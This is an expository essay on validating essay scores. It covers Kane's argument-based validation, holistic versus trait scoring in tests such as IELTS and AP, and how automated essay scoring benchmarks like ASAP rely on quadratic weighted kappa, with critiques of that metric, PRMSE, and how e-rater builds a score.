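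A program could check its own scores by having specialists rescore a few hundred essays, with each specialist scoring only one trait, and comparing the correlations between traits with those from its usual readers. If the usual readers' correlations are much higher, part of the similarity comes from the scoring. If the correlations are about the same, the traits may really go together in those students' writing, or all the readers may share the same bias. The program would need to plant errors in some essays to find out which.

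## Which score suits which decision

When a rater's overall impression of an essay influences every trait score (the halo effect), the scores can mislead a teacher about a student's strengths and weaknesses, but they do little harm to a college that uses only their sum. Trait scores, like a count of misspelled words, can be valid for one use and not for another.

The measurement specialist Michael Kane (1990) built a method on this idea in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Kane argues that researchers validate an interpretation and use of test scores, never the test itself. Lederman (2018), in *Writing Assessment Validity*, quotes a later article in which Kane imagines someone handing him an unlabeled test booklet and asking him to validate it. He would first ask how people meant to interpret and use the scores, who would take the test, and in what setting.

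### From a score to a decision

Kane's interpretive argument is the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, including every assumption in it. The validity argument is the case for believing that reasoning. Researchers could collect evidence about a test forever, and those without a plan tend to collect whatever is easiest to get. Kane advises finding the most doubtful assumption in the interpretive argument and testing it.

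His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or remedial algebra. For this to make sense, calculus has to require algebra, the test has to measure the right algebra skills reliably, and the cutoff has to be in the right place. Even with an accurate test, the remedial course has to work, and the students who passed the test must be ones who would have gained little from that course. The college also assumes that two courses are better than one redesigned course that everyone could follow.

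Justifying a decision based on an essay score usually takes three steps. The first is to infer from one essay, scored by particular readers, how the student would do on similar essays with other readers. The second is to infer from test essays how the student will write in college or at work, and the third is to decide what action that justifies. Agreement between readers, the evidence programs report most often, supports only part of the first step.

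Lederman explains that scores from a highly standardized test are likely to match scores on similar tests but may be a poor guide to students' writing elsewhere. A folder of coursework has the opposite problem. It resembles real writing, but the students wrote on different topics and had different amounts of time and help.

### Two essays with the same score

Suppose an essay question asks whether a town should make its buses free. Ana argues that the town spends much of its fare income on collecting fares and that night-shift workers would gain most, and she answers the objection that the buses would be too crowded. She changes tense mid-sentence, and some of her sentences need a second reading. Ben writes error-free paragraphs about how transport matters to everyone and society must act. Several readers score both essays on six-point scales, so differences between their scores are unlikely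 to be due to chance.

| | Ideas | Organization | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Few real essays are this lopsided, but the contrast makes it easier to see what a single score can support.

### Ranking applicants

A college with 500 applicants for 200 places has to rank them, and a single score does that. By relying on the score, the college assumes that other readers and another essay question would produce much the same order, that higher scorers will write better in its courses, and that the score weights the qualities of writing as the college would. The score doesn't show why each applicant ranks where they do.

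Ana and Ben tie only because the three traits count equally. If ideas count double, Ana gets 4.5 and Ben gets 3.5, and if language counts double, the order reverses. A philosophy department could reasonably rank Ana first, while a firm hiring proofreaders could reasonably rank Ben first.

One of the first examinations to use pooled holistic scores used them only to separate borderline cases. Haswell and Elliot describe how, in spring 1940, the chief examiner for Devon, England, had about 2,500 children write an essay as part of the 11-plus, the examination that decided who went to grammar school. These children had scored in the middle third on a short-answer test. Four teachers read each essay quickly, and the examiners averaged their marks. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the examination, preferred impression marks for selection but thought analytic marking had "obvious advantages" for teaching.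 He also believed that a proper validity study would have to follow the children into grammar school, a point Kane made four decades later.

The English Language Testing Service (ELTS), a British test for foreign students, was meant both to screen applicants and to help those admitted succeed. The International English Language Testing System (IELTS) replaced it in 1989. ELTS adopted profile scoring, with separate scores for several qualities of writing, in 1985 because a single score gave too little diagnostic information. But in 1988 Hamp-Lyons noted that two older tests with a single score predicted students' success as well as ELTS did. In her view, the right design depended on which of the two purposes the test served. Her comparison covered whole tests, including reading and listening, so it doesn't show that writing traits add nothing to predictions. But it suggests that a university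 that only wants to screen applicants may gain little from a profile.

### Passing and failing

Over 11,000 organisations use IELTS for selection, according to IELTS, and universities commonly set a minimum score. IDP IELTS, one of the test's owners, explains that examiners score each of two writing tasks on four equally weighted criteria: how well the answer does the task, coherence and cohesion, vocabulary, and grammar. The writing band is the average of these scores, with the second task counting more, rounded to the nearest half band. Suppose that on both tasks Ana scored 7 on every criterion except grammar, where she got 5, and Ben scored 7 on every criterion except doing the task, where he got 5. Both would have a writing band of 6.5 and would meet a university's minimum of 6.5.

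A university that sets a minimum overall score has to assume that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. It also needs examiners who can place essays on the correct side of that minimum. IELTS (2023) describes a 2019 survey of 436 examiners. On the criterion for answering an essay question, only 37% felt confident using band 9 and 44% using band 8, compared with 64% to 84% for most other bands. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean inaccurate scoring. Doubts about the difference between an 8 and a 9 hardly affect a university that requires 6.5, but they are serious for a scholarship committee choosing among the best applicants. Some examiners also had trouble telling a 7 from an 8, so a minimum of 7.5 would be less secure than one of 6.5.

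In placement, whether Ana and Ben should be treated alike depends on the course. Suppose a college requires a 5 for its regular writing course and sends both of them to a remedial one. This is defensible if the remedial course teaches both argument and sentences, and if students like them do better afterwards. If the course is mostly grammar drills, it may help Ana, but Ben will spend a term practicing what he can already do. A single score can't reveal this problem, however closely readers agree on the score.

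Lederman thinks Kane's method still asks too little of colleges, because they could stop once their argument for using a test looks coherent and plausible. A college that designs its own placement test also teaches the students it places, so he wants it to find out what happened to them, including whether the test harmed some social groups more than others. Specialists disagree about whether such consequences are part of validity, partly because testing companies don't control how others use their scores. That reason doesn't apply to a college that uses its own test. Kane's algebra example already requires an effective remedial course, so his view is closer to Lederman's than the criticism suggests. Lederman's main addition is a deliberate search for unintended harm.

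A program can also change which essays pass by changing its rubric. In 2019 the College Board replaced the nine-point holistic scale for essays in Advanced Placement (AP) English Language, an exam that can earn high-school students college credit. The new six-point analytic scale gives one point for a thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. It has no row for grammar. Ana would probably get 5 or 6 and Ben 2 or 3, so they would no longer tie.

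But students don't receive these part scores. The College Board combines three essays with a multiple-choice section, which counts for 45%, and reports one grade from 1 to 5. The new rubric changed how readers score essays but added no detail to the student's report.

### Feedback to a writer

Ana and Ben can't tell from an overall score of 4 what to work on. If a teacher gave both of them the same advice, such as "develop your points and proofread carefully", each would need only half of it.

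Trait scores can support different advice but need more evidence. Kane treats each score in a profile as a separate premise, so a report with three scores needs evidence for all three and for the differences between them. On the TOEFL essays, several trait scores failed Haberman's test, and some of the differences between trait scores were mostly measurement error.

Feedback also rests on an assumption about the cause of the weakness. Ana's 2 for language might mean that she doesn't know how English tenses work, or that she ran out of time to check them. No scoring method could show which from one draft, but a teacher could find out by handing back the essay and asking her to correct it without a time limit. If she fixes most of the errors, she needs practice in finishing early, not grammar lessons.

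The redesigned SAT essay of 2016 gave students separate scores for reading, analysis and writing, and no total. These scores were more useful to a student deciding what to practice than to an admissions office ranking applicants. A college that wanted to rank applicants by their essays had to combine the scores itself, which at least made it decide how much each should count. The College Board discontinued the optional essay for most students in 2021.

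### Tracking a school or a state

When a government tracks the writing of a whole state, random errors in individual scores matter much less. If each student's score is typically off by 0.7 points in a random direction, the average of 2,500 students is typically off by only 0.014. But if this year's readers are 0.1 points harsher than last year's, the average falls by 0.1 however many students take part. An accurate trend in overall scores therefore depends on keeping the questions, the readers and the standard stable.

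The average also does not show why scores changed or stayed the same. If every student in a state wrote like Ana in one decade and like Ben in the next, the average would be 4 both times, and the state might conclude that students' writing had not changed.

Trait scores suit groups better than individuals in one respect, because averaging removes much of the random error that makes a single student's profile unreliable, though it doesn't remove halo. If spelling errors lower every reader's opinion of students' ideas, then when spelling gets worse across a state, its students' ideas will seem weaker too.

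The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a continuing, nationally representative measure of trends, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets its policy. NAEP added primary-trait scoring to holistic scoring in its second writing assessment, in 1973–74, because the holistic scores gave too little diagnostic information. It also checked whether particular content was present in the writing of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Unlike an admissions office, NAEP doesn't have to choose one score, so it can use a holistic score to follow overall quality, a primary-trait score to measure success at a task, and a checklist to record details.

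AP English Language shows that an exam's headline figure can be a very poor way to track progress over time. The share of students earning a grade of 3 or higher stayed between 54% and 62% from 2008 to 2024, then jumped from 55% to 74% in 2025. Several hundred thousand students are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year. The multiple-choice questions went from five answer choices to four in 2025, and the totals needed for each grade can vary between administrations. Someone using the grades to judge a school's teaching would have to separate these effects from real progress.

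### What scales do to teaching

A rubric can influence students long before anyone scores their essays. Since May 2023, when IELTS made its examiners' full writing scales public, candidates have been able to practice against the descriptions examiners use. An AP teacher who knows that a thesis is worth one point in six will probably make sure every student writes one.

E. Percival, whose 1966 study identified traits that influence impression marks, worried that teachers would teach those traits separately. Exercises in punctuation, sentence formation and vocabulary "will not alone produce skill in composition", he wrote, because writers have to combine these elements. Sarah Freedman argued from her experiment with rewritten papers that if society values content and organization as much as her readers did, teachers should first help students develop their ideas logically, whereas many college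 courses began with mechanics. Her experiment shows what those readers rewarded, but students might still need something else.

Percival warned of a danger but didn't measure it. George Hillocks's 1986 review of writing instruction, which Haswell and Elliot cite, provides better evidence. In the most effective approach, with an effect size of 0.44, students had clear and specific objectives and worked on problems together. This supports telling Ana that this month's goal is verb tenses, but it doesn't show that putting a 2 for language on her report would help.

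### Is any list of traits too narrow?

One group of college composition teachers listed 124 criteria for evaluating writing, while a typical analytic rubric has between four and ten. Bob Broad argued in *What We Really Value* (2003) that writing programs should go beyond standard rubrics and find out what their own teachers value by studying how they discuss student work.

Fixed traits can also misrepresent learning. Students who start to attempt longer sentences and less familiar words may make more errors for a while, which will lower their language scores. The vocabulary scale that IELTS reviewed in 2019 included the idea of a "risk-taker", but examiners found it hard to apply. They had similar trouble with a band 9 description that required an answer to which nothing could reasonably be added, because something always can be. Rewording a scale can make its traits clearer but can't add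 a quality that the scale leaves out. IELTS reworded its scales, had 100 examiners mark 1,000 responses with both the old and new versions, and introduced the new ones in May 2023.

The 124 criteria surely overlap a lot, and nobody could score them all. In the experiment with specialist raters, four traits amounted to at most two distinguishable qualities. Many of the 124 may matter a lot in a few papers and not at all in the rest. Humor, for example, could make one essay on free buses memorable and be absent from the next fifty, and a holistic reader can reward it when it appears.

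Holistic scoring is open to the same objection, because readers bring their own unwritten criteria. Researchers trying to compare essays by students in Finland, Korea and the United States decided that holistic scoring would fail because the communities differed too much in what they valued.

Kane's approach makes the objection easier to answer, because whether a list of traits is too narrow depends on the claim the scores are meant to support. Scores for ideas, organization and language may be enough to support the claim that a student can argue clearly in a timed essay. They can't support the claim that the student writes well in general, and adding more traits wouldn't help much, because the evidence would still be one timed essay. To make the broader claim, a college needs to see other kinds of writing.

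## Why essay-scoring benchmarks use one number

Developers of automated essay scoring (AES) systems, which learn to score essays from human scores, usually start with whatever scored essays they can get. Since 2012 most of them have used essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored on the data-science site Kaggle. Pupils in US grades 7 to 10 wrote these essays for state tests, and about 13,000 of them, on eight questions, are public. Researchers rank AES systems by how closely they reproduce one overall score per essay.

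### What "overall" means in ASAP

The questions came from six states with different rubrics. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, examined the competition's materials and found that the eight overall scores measure quite different things.

| Set | Task | Average words | What the overall score is | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter to a newspaper about computers | 365 | Two readers' single scores, added | 2–12 |
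| 2 | Letter to a newspaper about library censorship | 381 | One reader's score for ideas, organization, style and voice | 1–6 |
| 3 | How a setting affects a cyclist | 109 | Higher of two scores for understanding a text | 0–3 |
| 4 | Why a story ends as it does | 94 | Higher of two scores for understanding a text | 0–3 |
| 5 | The mood of a memoir | 122 | Higher of two scores for understanding a text | 0–4 |
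| 6 | Docking airships at the Empire State Building | 153 | Higher of two scores for understanding a text | 0–4 |
| 7 | Story about patience | 168 | Total of trait scores | 0–30 |
| 8 | True story about laughter | 605 | Weighted total of trait scores | 0–60 |

The ranges are those listed in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), but set 8's scores can't actually go below 10. *Discovering the Predictive Power of Five Baseline Writing Competences* (Kumar, Fraser and Boulanger, 2017) describes them as weighted sums of four rubric scores. Each trait runs from 2 to 12 once two readers' scores are added, so four traits would total 8 to 48, and doubling one of them gives 10 to 60. The same arithmetic probably explains why sources give different maximums for set 7. Its four traits are worth up to 6 points each, which adds up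 to 24, the maximum Perelman gives, or 30 if one trait counts double.

Only set 1, about one essay in seven, has a holistic score for writing in the strict sense. Set 2 comes close, but its readers scored grammar and spelling separately, and the benchmark's "overall" score leaves out those scores. Sets 3 to 6, 55% of the essays, have a single score for the whole answer, but it measures reading. The notes for set 6, for example, list obstacles to landing an airship on a skyscraper that a good answer might mention, such as flammable gases and violent winds. Sets 7 and 8 have composite scores.

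Researchers seldom make these distinctions. Wang and colleagues describe all eight sets as having holistic scores, and so do Li and Ng (2025), in *Graph-Based Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*. The confusion can affect results. In Li and Ng's analysis, the overall score correlates most strongly with style (.88). But only set 7 has style scores, and its overall score is a total that includes them, so the style score is partly being correlated with itself.

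### Quadratic weighted kappa

The standard measure of an AES system is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It squares the gap between the human score and the program's score on each essay, and compares the average with what it would be if someone shuffled the program's scores at random among the essays:

QWK = 1 − Σ*w*<sub>ij</sub>*O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>ij</sub>, where *w*<sub>ij</sub> = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

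Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays that got score *i* from the human and *j* from the program, *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected if the scores were shuffled, and *N* is the number of points on the scale. Perfect agreement gives 1 and shuffled scores give about 0. Because the gaps are squared, one two-point gap counts as much as four one-point gaps.

Suppose a human and two programs score four essays on a six-point scale.

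| Essay | Human | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Program A's squared gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The shuffled average comes from pairing each of the four human scores with each of A's four scores. The squared gaps of those 16 pairs add up to 24, an average of 1.5. (The *N* − 1 in the formula cancels out.) A's QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5 = .67. Program B always scores essays one point too high, so its average squared gap is 1. Its shuffled average is 3.5, and its QWK is 1 − 1/3.5 = .71.

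Program B gets every score wrong and still beats Program A, which gets half of them right. B spreads its scores out as widely as the human does, while A gives nothing but 2s and 3s. A little algebra shows how much this matters. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores, *s*<sub>h</sub> and *s*<sub>p</sub> are their standard deviations, and *d* is the difference between their averages, then

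QWK = 2*r s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>p</sub> / (*s*<sub>h</sub>² + *s*<sub>p</sub>² + *d*²).

When the averages and spreads match, QWK equals the correlation. Any mismatch lowers it.

Benchmarks that use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can reward developers for moving a program's scores further from the human scores. Developers usually train a program to keep its squared errors small, which pulls its scores toward the average when an essay is hard to judge. If the program's scores correlate with the human scores at .70 and have the spread that minimizes squared error, QWK is .66. A developer can then stretch the scores away from the average until their spread matches that of the human scores. This raises QWK to .70, but it also raises the average squared error from 51% to 60% of the variance of the human scores.

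QWK also depends on how much the essays' scores vary. Suppose a program matches the reader on half the essays and is one point off on the other half, and its scores have the same average and variance as the reader's. If that variance is 1.5, as it might be across a whole state, QWK is .83. If it is 0.5, as it might be in a selective school, QWK is .50, even though the program makes the same errors.

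Perelman cites a 1996 finding by Brenner and Kliebsch that QWK tends to rise as a scale gets more points, most steeply between two and five, while ordinary kappa falls. QWK is probably lower on short scales partly because rounding to a few score points adds a lot of error relative to the spread of scores. ASAP's scales run from four points to more than fifty, so a QWK of .75 on one essay set isn't equivalent to .75 on another.

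Set 8 shows that a system can have a high QWK and still rarely predict the exact score. Kumar and colleagues built a deliberately simple model with five features, including spelling accuracy and variety of vocabulary. Its QWK was .73, although it matched the final score on only 10% of the essays and came within two points on 49%. It still ranked fourth among ten systems, including commercial ones, on a combination of measures. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the established systems were probably scoring essays in a similarly shallow way.

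QWK also does not show why two scores agree. In set 1, the number of different words in an essay correlates at .83 with its overall score. If that count were rescaled to have the same average and spread as the scores, its QWK would also be about .83. The nine commercial programs that the competition's organizers tested got between .66 and .82 on other essays from the same set. A program could therefore get the same QWK by understanding every argument or by counting different words.

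### Was the comparison with human readers fair?

Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported in 2012 that nine essay-scoring programs scored essays about as well as people did, and newspapers repeated the claim. Les Perelman's main objection is that Shermis and Hamner judged the human readers by their agreement with each other, but judged the programs by their agreement with the final score.

In sets 3 to 6, the final score is the higher of the two readers' scores. If an essay's quality is really 3.4, two competent readers might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and the final score is 4 in three of these four cases. A program trained on final scores can learn to round up, but human readers have no instruction to do so. The final scores on these sets average 0.12 to 0.18 points above the readers' own, while the difference on the other sets is close to zero. The programs' typical QWK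 on set 5 was .81, compared with .74 between the readers, and some of that lead must come from using the higher score.

Set 2 allows a cleaner comparison because the first reader's score was the final score, so the second reader and the programs had the same target. For the main score, the second reader got a QWK of .80 and the programs got .62 to .74. Set 2 was also one of only three sets with essays of substantial length, and Perelman takes the result as evidence that people were more reliable than the machines.

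That seems right for set 2, but he is too hard on pooled scores in general. The sum of two readers' scores is a better estimate of an essay's quality than one reader's score, so it is a sensible target for a program. It is unfair, though, to compare a program's agreement with the pooled score to one reader's agreement with another. The nine programs were also compared on many sets at once, without significance tests. Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had made the absence of these tests a condition of taking part.

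Perelman also found that 28 of the programs' 81 QWKs fell below .70, a common minimum for AES systems, compared with only one of the nine human QWKs. The usual argument for this minimum applies to correlations but not to QWK. Scores that correlate at .70 share about half their variation, because .70 squared is about one half. Program A in the example above has a QWK of .67, below the minimum, although its scores share 80% of their variation with the human scores.

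### PRMSE and noisy human scores

Human scores contain errors, and these errors lower a program's QWK. In 2020 Anastassia Loukina, Nitin Madnani and several colleagues showed that the quality of the human ratings strongly affects the usual measures, so results aren't comparable across essays scored by different readers. They proposed judging AES systems by the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), the statistic that Haberman's test uses to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting. For AES, PRMSE estimates how well a program predicts the average score an essay would get from an unlimited number of readers.

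Suppose two districts use the same program on equally varied essays, but one district has careful readers and the other has careless ones.

| | Careful readers | Careless readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap between two readers | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Average squared gap between program and one reader | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Variance of one reader's scores | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| QWK of program with one reader | .72 | .57 |
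| PRMSE of program | .70 | .70 |

The calculation for the careful readers goes like this:

1. Halve the average squared gap between two readers, since each of them contributes half of it. One reader's error variance is 0.25.
2. Subtract this from the gap between the program and a reader. The program's own error is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30.
3. Subtract it from the variance of the reader's scores as well. The true scores have a variance of 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.00.
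4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/1.00 = .70.

In the other district, one reader's error variance is 0.75, and the same steps give 0.30 and 1.00. Someone who looked only at QWK would approve the program in the first district and reject it in the second.

A similar correction narrows the gap between sets 1 and 8 in ASAP. The median commercial program correlated at .80 with the final scores in set 1 and at .70 in set 8, but set 8's readers also agreed less with each other (.61 against .73). Correcting for the reliability of two pooled readers raises the correlations to about .87 and .80, so roughly a third of the gap came from the lower reliability of set 8's human scores.

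PRMSE requires some essays to have two independent scores, and if only a few do, the estimate of reader error will be unreliable. It also assumes that readers' errors are random. If every reader overrates long essays, averaging more readers won't remove the bias, and a program that rewards length will get a high PRMSE for predicting it. PRMSE measures agreement with readers better than QWK does, but it can't detect errors that all readers share.

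### Why researchers keep one target

Essay-scoring benchmarks use one number mainly because overall scores are what researchers can get. ASAP's organizers spent three months asking every state for long essays and still received many one-paragraph answers. Most of ASAP's essay sets had no separate trait scores until Mathias and Bhattacharyya added them in 2018, in an extension called ASAP++.

Trait scores also take more work to collect. For ICLE++, their corpus of persuasive essays by university students learning English, Li and Ng had two readers score ten traits on each of 1,006 essays. That required 20,120 judgments before any discussion of disagreements, compared with 2,012 for the overall score.

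The ICLE++ readers also agreed more about overall quality than about any trait. Lower agreement among readers reduces the QWK that even an excellent program can reach, so developers who want to see progress have a reason to prefer the overall score.

One score per essay also lets researchers train a model by minimizing a single quantity, the average squared error. A developer who adds traits has to decide how much each one counts. Li and Ng's 2025 system weights the overall score and the traits equally and skips any trait that a question lacks. It rescales every score to run from 0 to 1, which is convenient but hides the differences between ASAP's sets. A 2 out of 3 for understanding the cyclist's story and a 40 out of 60 for the story about laughter both become .67, and training treats them alike.

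Finally, one number lets researchers rank systems in a single list. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eleven systems, overall QWK on ASAP runs from .718 to .778. A neural network from 2017 gets .750, and Wang and colleagues' own system from May 2026 gets .777. When Li and Ng reran the published code of a rival system, RMTS, its overall QWK was .729 instead of the reported .755. That drop of .026 is about as large as the .027 gain from the 2017 system to the 2026 one.

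A model's score also depends on how the results are averaged. In their ICLE++ paper, Li and Ng get a QWK of .760 for one model on ASAP if they average over random fifths of the data and .745 if they average over the eight sets. The second method gives set 8's 723 essays as much weight as set 5's 1,805. The order of the systems also changes if they are ranked by their average over all traits. The system with the highest overall QWK, .778, falls well behind Wang and colleagues' system, which trails it by only .001 on overall QWK.

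### The same models on ICLE++

Li and Ng presented ICLE++ in June 2024, partly to find out whether success on ASAP carries over to other essays. The strongest model they tested for overall scoring, published by Masaki Uto and colleagues in 2020, combines the language model BERT with hand-made measures such as essay length. When Li and Ng trained and tested it separately on each corpus, it got a QWK of .76 on ASAP and .40 on ICLE++. Another model, tested on questions it had not seen in training, got .60 on ASAP and .25 on ICLE++.

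Essay length explains some of the gap. In ASAP, the text feature that correlated most strongly with the overall score was the number of different words, at .69. In ICLE++, where most essays have between 500 and 600 words, the same count correlated at only .10. The best feature there was a readability index based on word and sentence length, which correlated at .31 but at only .05 in ASAP. Within every ASAP set, the best single feature was a count of characters or of different words, with correlations between .67 and .83.

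Two other differences put ICLE++ at a disadvantage. It is much smaller, so Uto's model trained on about 800 essays instead of nearly 8,000. Its scores are also close together. Nine essays in ten got 2.5, 3 or 3.5, and the standard deviation is half a point, which is one step on the scale. As in the selective school example, a narrow spread lowers QWK even if a program's errors stay the same.

But the narrow spread can't fully explain the model's QWK of .40, because the two human readers reached .81 on the same essays. The model's scores were off by 0.34 points on average. By my calculation from the published score distribution, a program that gave every essay a 3 would be off by 0.38. This small difference suggests the model had learned very little, although a QWK of .40 makes it look moderately useful.

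The overall scores in ICLE++ are also largely predictable from the readers' trait scores. Li and Ng predicted them from the ten trait scores alone and got a QWK of .82. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the same people gave both kinds of score. Still, a reader who could judge traits such as persuasiveness and development could largely predict the overall score, and the models that did well on ASAP couldn't judge these traits well enough to do so.

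Newer systems have raised the ASAP figure only slightly, to .771 (Li and Ng, November 2025) and .777 (Wang and colleagues). These results don't show how well such systems would do on ICLE++. The .40 came from a 2020 model, so it doesn't show the limits of today's much larger language models, but it is a good reason to doubt that a gain of .01 on ASAP means better scoring of other essays.

### Scores in the newer corpora

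Several newer collections avoid ASAP's mixture of scales, but they differ in whether the main score is holistic and whether they also provide trait scores.

| Corpus | Essays | Overall score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (2012) | About 13,000 public | Varies by question | Traits for two questions, others added in 2018 |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | About 26,000 | Holistic, 1–6 | Effectiveness of each part of the argument |
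| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 | Holistic, for command of English | Six language traits |
| ICLE++ (2024) | 1,006 | Holistic, 1–4 | Ten traits |
| ASAP 2.0 | About 24,000 | Holistic, 1–6 | None |
| DREsS (new essays) | 2,279 | Total of the trait scores | Content, organization, language |

PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The Learning Agency's *Competition Data* describes the version used in a Kaggle contest, in which the essays answer 15 questions and are divided into elements such as claims and evidence. Each element is rated for effectiveness. These ratings can show that an essay has a strong claim and weak evidence, but they aren't trait scores, because they apply to passages and not to qualities of the whole essay.

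ELLIPSE has essays by secondary-school students who are learning English, each with an overall score and scores for six traits: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. All of these scores measure command of the language, so a student with a poor argument in fluent English could get top marks throughout. Wang and colleagues used the part that Kaggle released, which has 3,930 essays with trait scores but no overall score. A developer who trains on that part has to score the traits or combine them into a composite.

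*Dataset for Rubric-based Essay Scoring* describes DREsS, which includes a total score alongside scores for content, organization and language. A system that predicts this total is predicting the sum of the trait scores, as with the laughter stories in ASAP. A researcher who compares the system's QWK with a result on PERSUADE is therefore comparing two different tasks.

ASAP 2.0, the successor to the 2012 dataset, contains argumentative essays based on source texts, all scored on one six-point scale. This fixes the worst problem with the original, since a 4 now means the same thing for every question. But developers have only one overall score per essay to train on.

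## What a system learns when it is trained to match the overall score

Testing programs that want a computer to score essays usually argue that the computer's scores agree with trained readers' scores about as closely as the readers agree with each other. Because they treat the readers' scores as the standard, they conclude that a 4 from the computer means what a 4 from a reader means.

Scoring programs often agree with human readers about as closely as the readers agree with each other. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1997 study of essays by prospective teachers in which the scores of pairs of readers correlated at a median of .65, and a program's scores correlated with readers' scores at .72. In Texas, a computer scores most of the written answers on the state's reading tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas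 STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives figures for eight essay questions. On average, two people gave the same score for ideas to 64% of the essays, and the two computer models behind the state's scores matched a person's score on 66% and 69%.

Matching people this well is easier than it sounds, because a reader's score reflects partly what readers in general would think of the essay and partly that reader's own inconsistency. If two readers correlate at .65, a program that reproduced the readers' consensus perfectly would correlate with either of them at .81, the square root of .65, because it would add no inconsistency of its own. The 1997 program reached .72, which beat the second reader. Its correlation with the consensus was therefore about .72/.81, or .89, so it captured about 80% of the variation in the consensus.

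In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) overlook this when they argue that no program could agree with a reader more closely than another reader does. Their program agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did on nine of their ten groups of essays.

The readers' scores are also an imperfect standard. In the experiments with planted errors, trainee teachers gave lower scores for support of arguments when an essay had more spelling mistakes. A program that predicted those teachers' scores perfectly would do the same.

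### Qualities and their stand-ins

Ellis Page, who built the first essay-scoring program in 1966, distinguished between the qualities readers care about, such as diction and fluency, and the things a computer can count. He called the qualities "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and their countable stand-ins "proxes", short for approximations. His first program used about 30 proxes, including average sentence length and the number of paragraphs, and combined them by regression into the weighted sum that best predicted readers' scores.

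A prox, a measurable stand-in for a quality of writing, works if writers who have the quality also tend to show the prox. People with large vocabularies use more long words, so average word length gives some indication of vocabulary. But training gives the program no information about why a prox predicts the scores, so it would keep a prox that makes an essay good, one that results from good writing, or one that happens to go with good writing among the students in the sample.

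In 1995, Page and Nancy Petersen listed three objections to automated scoring. The humanistic objection is that a computer can't appreciate an essay as a person does. The defensive objection is that students can fool it, and the construct objection is that proxes aren't what matters in an essay. Attali and Burstein suggest that the gap between proxes and trins is narrowing because programs can now give specific feedback as well as a score.

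### A program that only counts words

The construct objection is easiest to see with a program whose only prox is word count. Suppose it counts the words in each of the TOEFL essays that Lee and colleagues studied, then rescales the counts to match the average and spread of the readers' overall scores. Word count follows those scores so closely that the program's quadratic weighted kappa with them would be about .89 before its scores were rounded. The two readers of the ACT essays correlated at only .83 with each other.

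The comparison favors the system that only counts length, because Lee and colleagues chose essays across the whole range of quality and the ACT readers scored one trait at a time. But Attali and Burstein say it is common to find that scores based on length alone can agree with readers almost as well as readers agree with each other. They add that such a system is clearly not valid.

The word counter has both faults that testing specialists look for in a score. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the score fails to reflect part of what it is meant to measure. The counter does not measure whether a reason supports a claim, whether the paragraphs are in a sensible order or whether the sentences are grammatical. Two 300-word essays get the same score even if one is a careful argument and the other is a complaint about the exam.

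Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something the score isn't meant to measure. Here that includes typing speed and a willingness to pad. A student who types slowly loses points, while writing "due to the fact that" instead of "because" makes an essay four words longer.

Readers gave similar overall scores to the TOEFL essays with strong content and weak grammar and to those with strong language and ordinary content. A system that only counted words would put the two groups much further apart, because the essays with strong content were about 40% longer. Such cases are rare, so word count still correlates highly with the overall score.

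The usual argument for trusting a program's scores can fail even when readers are a good standard and the program agrees with them. The argument also needs evidence that the program agrees for a relevant reason and would keep agreeing once writers learned what it rewards.

### How e-rater builds a score

Serious scoring programs measure more than word count. ETS has used its e-rater program since 1999. The first version could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay, such as the number of infinitive clauses, words like "would" and "might", and phrases like "in conclusion". For each essay question, a regression kept the 8 to 12 features that best predicted readers' scores. The scoring rules could therefore differ between questions, and the same feature could raise scores on one question and lower them on another.

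Attali and Burstein's second version uses the same ten features for every question:

- **Errors:** four rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm.
- **Organization:** how close the essay comes to a model with an introduction, three main points that each have support, and a conclusion. A fourth main point earns nothing.
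- **Development:** the average length of those elements.
- **Vocabulary:** how rare the words are, and how long.
- **Topic:** two measures of how closely the essay's words match those in essays that readers have already scored.

The topic measures give a word more weight if it is frequent in an essay and rare across essays. The weight is (*F*/*F*<sub>max</sub>) × log(*N*/*N*<sub>w</sub>), where *F* is how often the word appears, *F*<sub>max</sub> is the count for the most frequent word, *N* is the number of training essays and *N*<sub>w</sub> is the number that contain the word. A word in every essay gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0. The program then finds the score level whose vocabulary is most like the essay's, and measures how similar the essay's vocabulary is to that of the best essays. These measures ignore word order, so an essay on docking airships gets the same credit for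 saying that hydrogen is dangerous and helium is safe as for saying the reverse.

Attali and Burstein's e-rater puts its ten features on a common scale, takes their weighted average, and adjusts the results to have the same mean and spread as one reader's scores. The score therefore combines proxies, but users read it as if it were a reader's holistic score.

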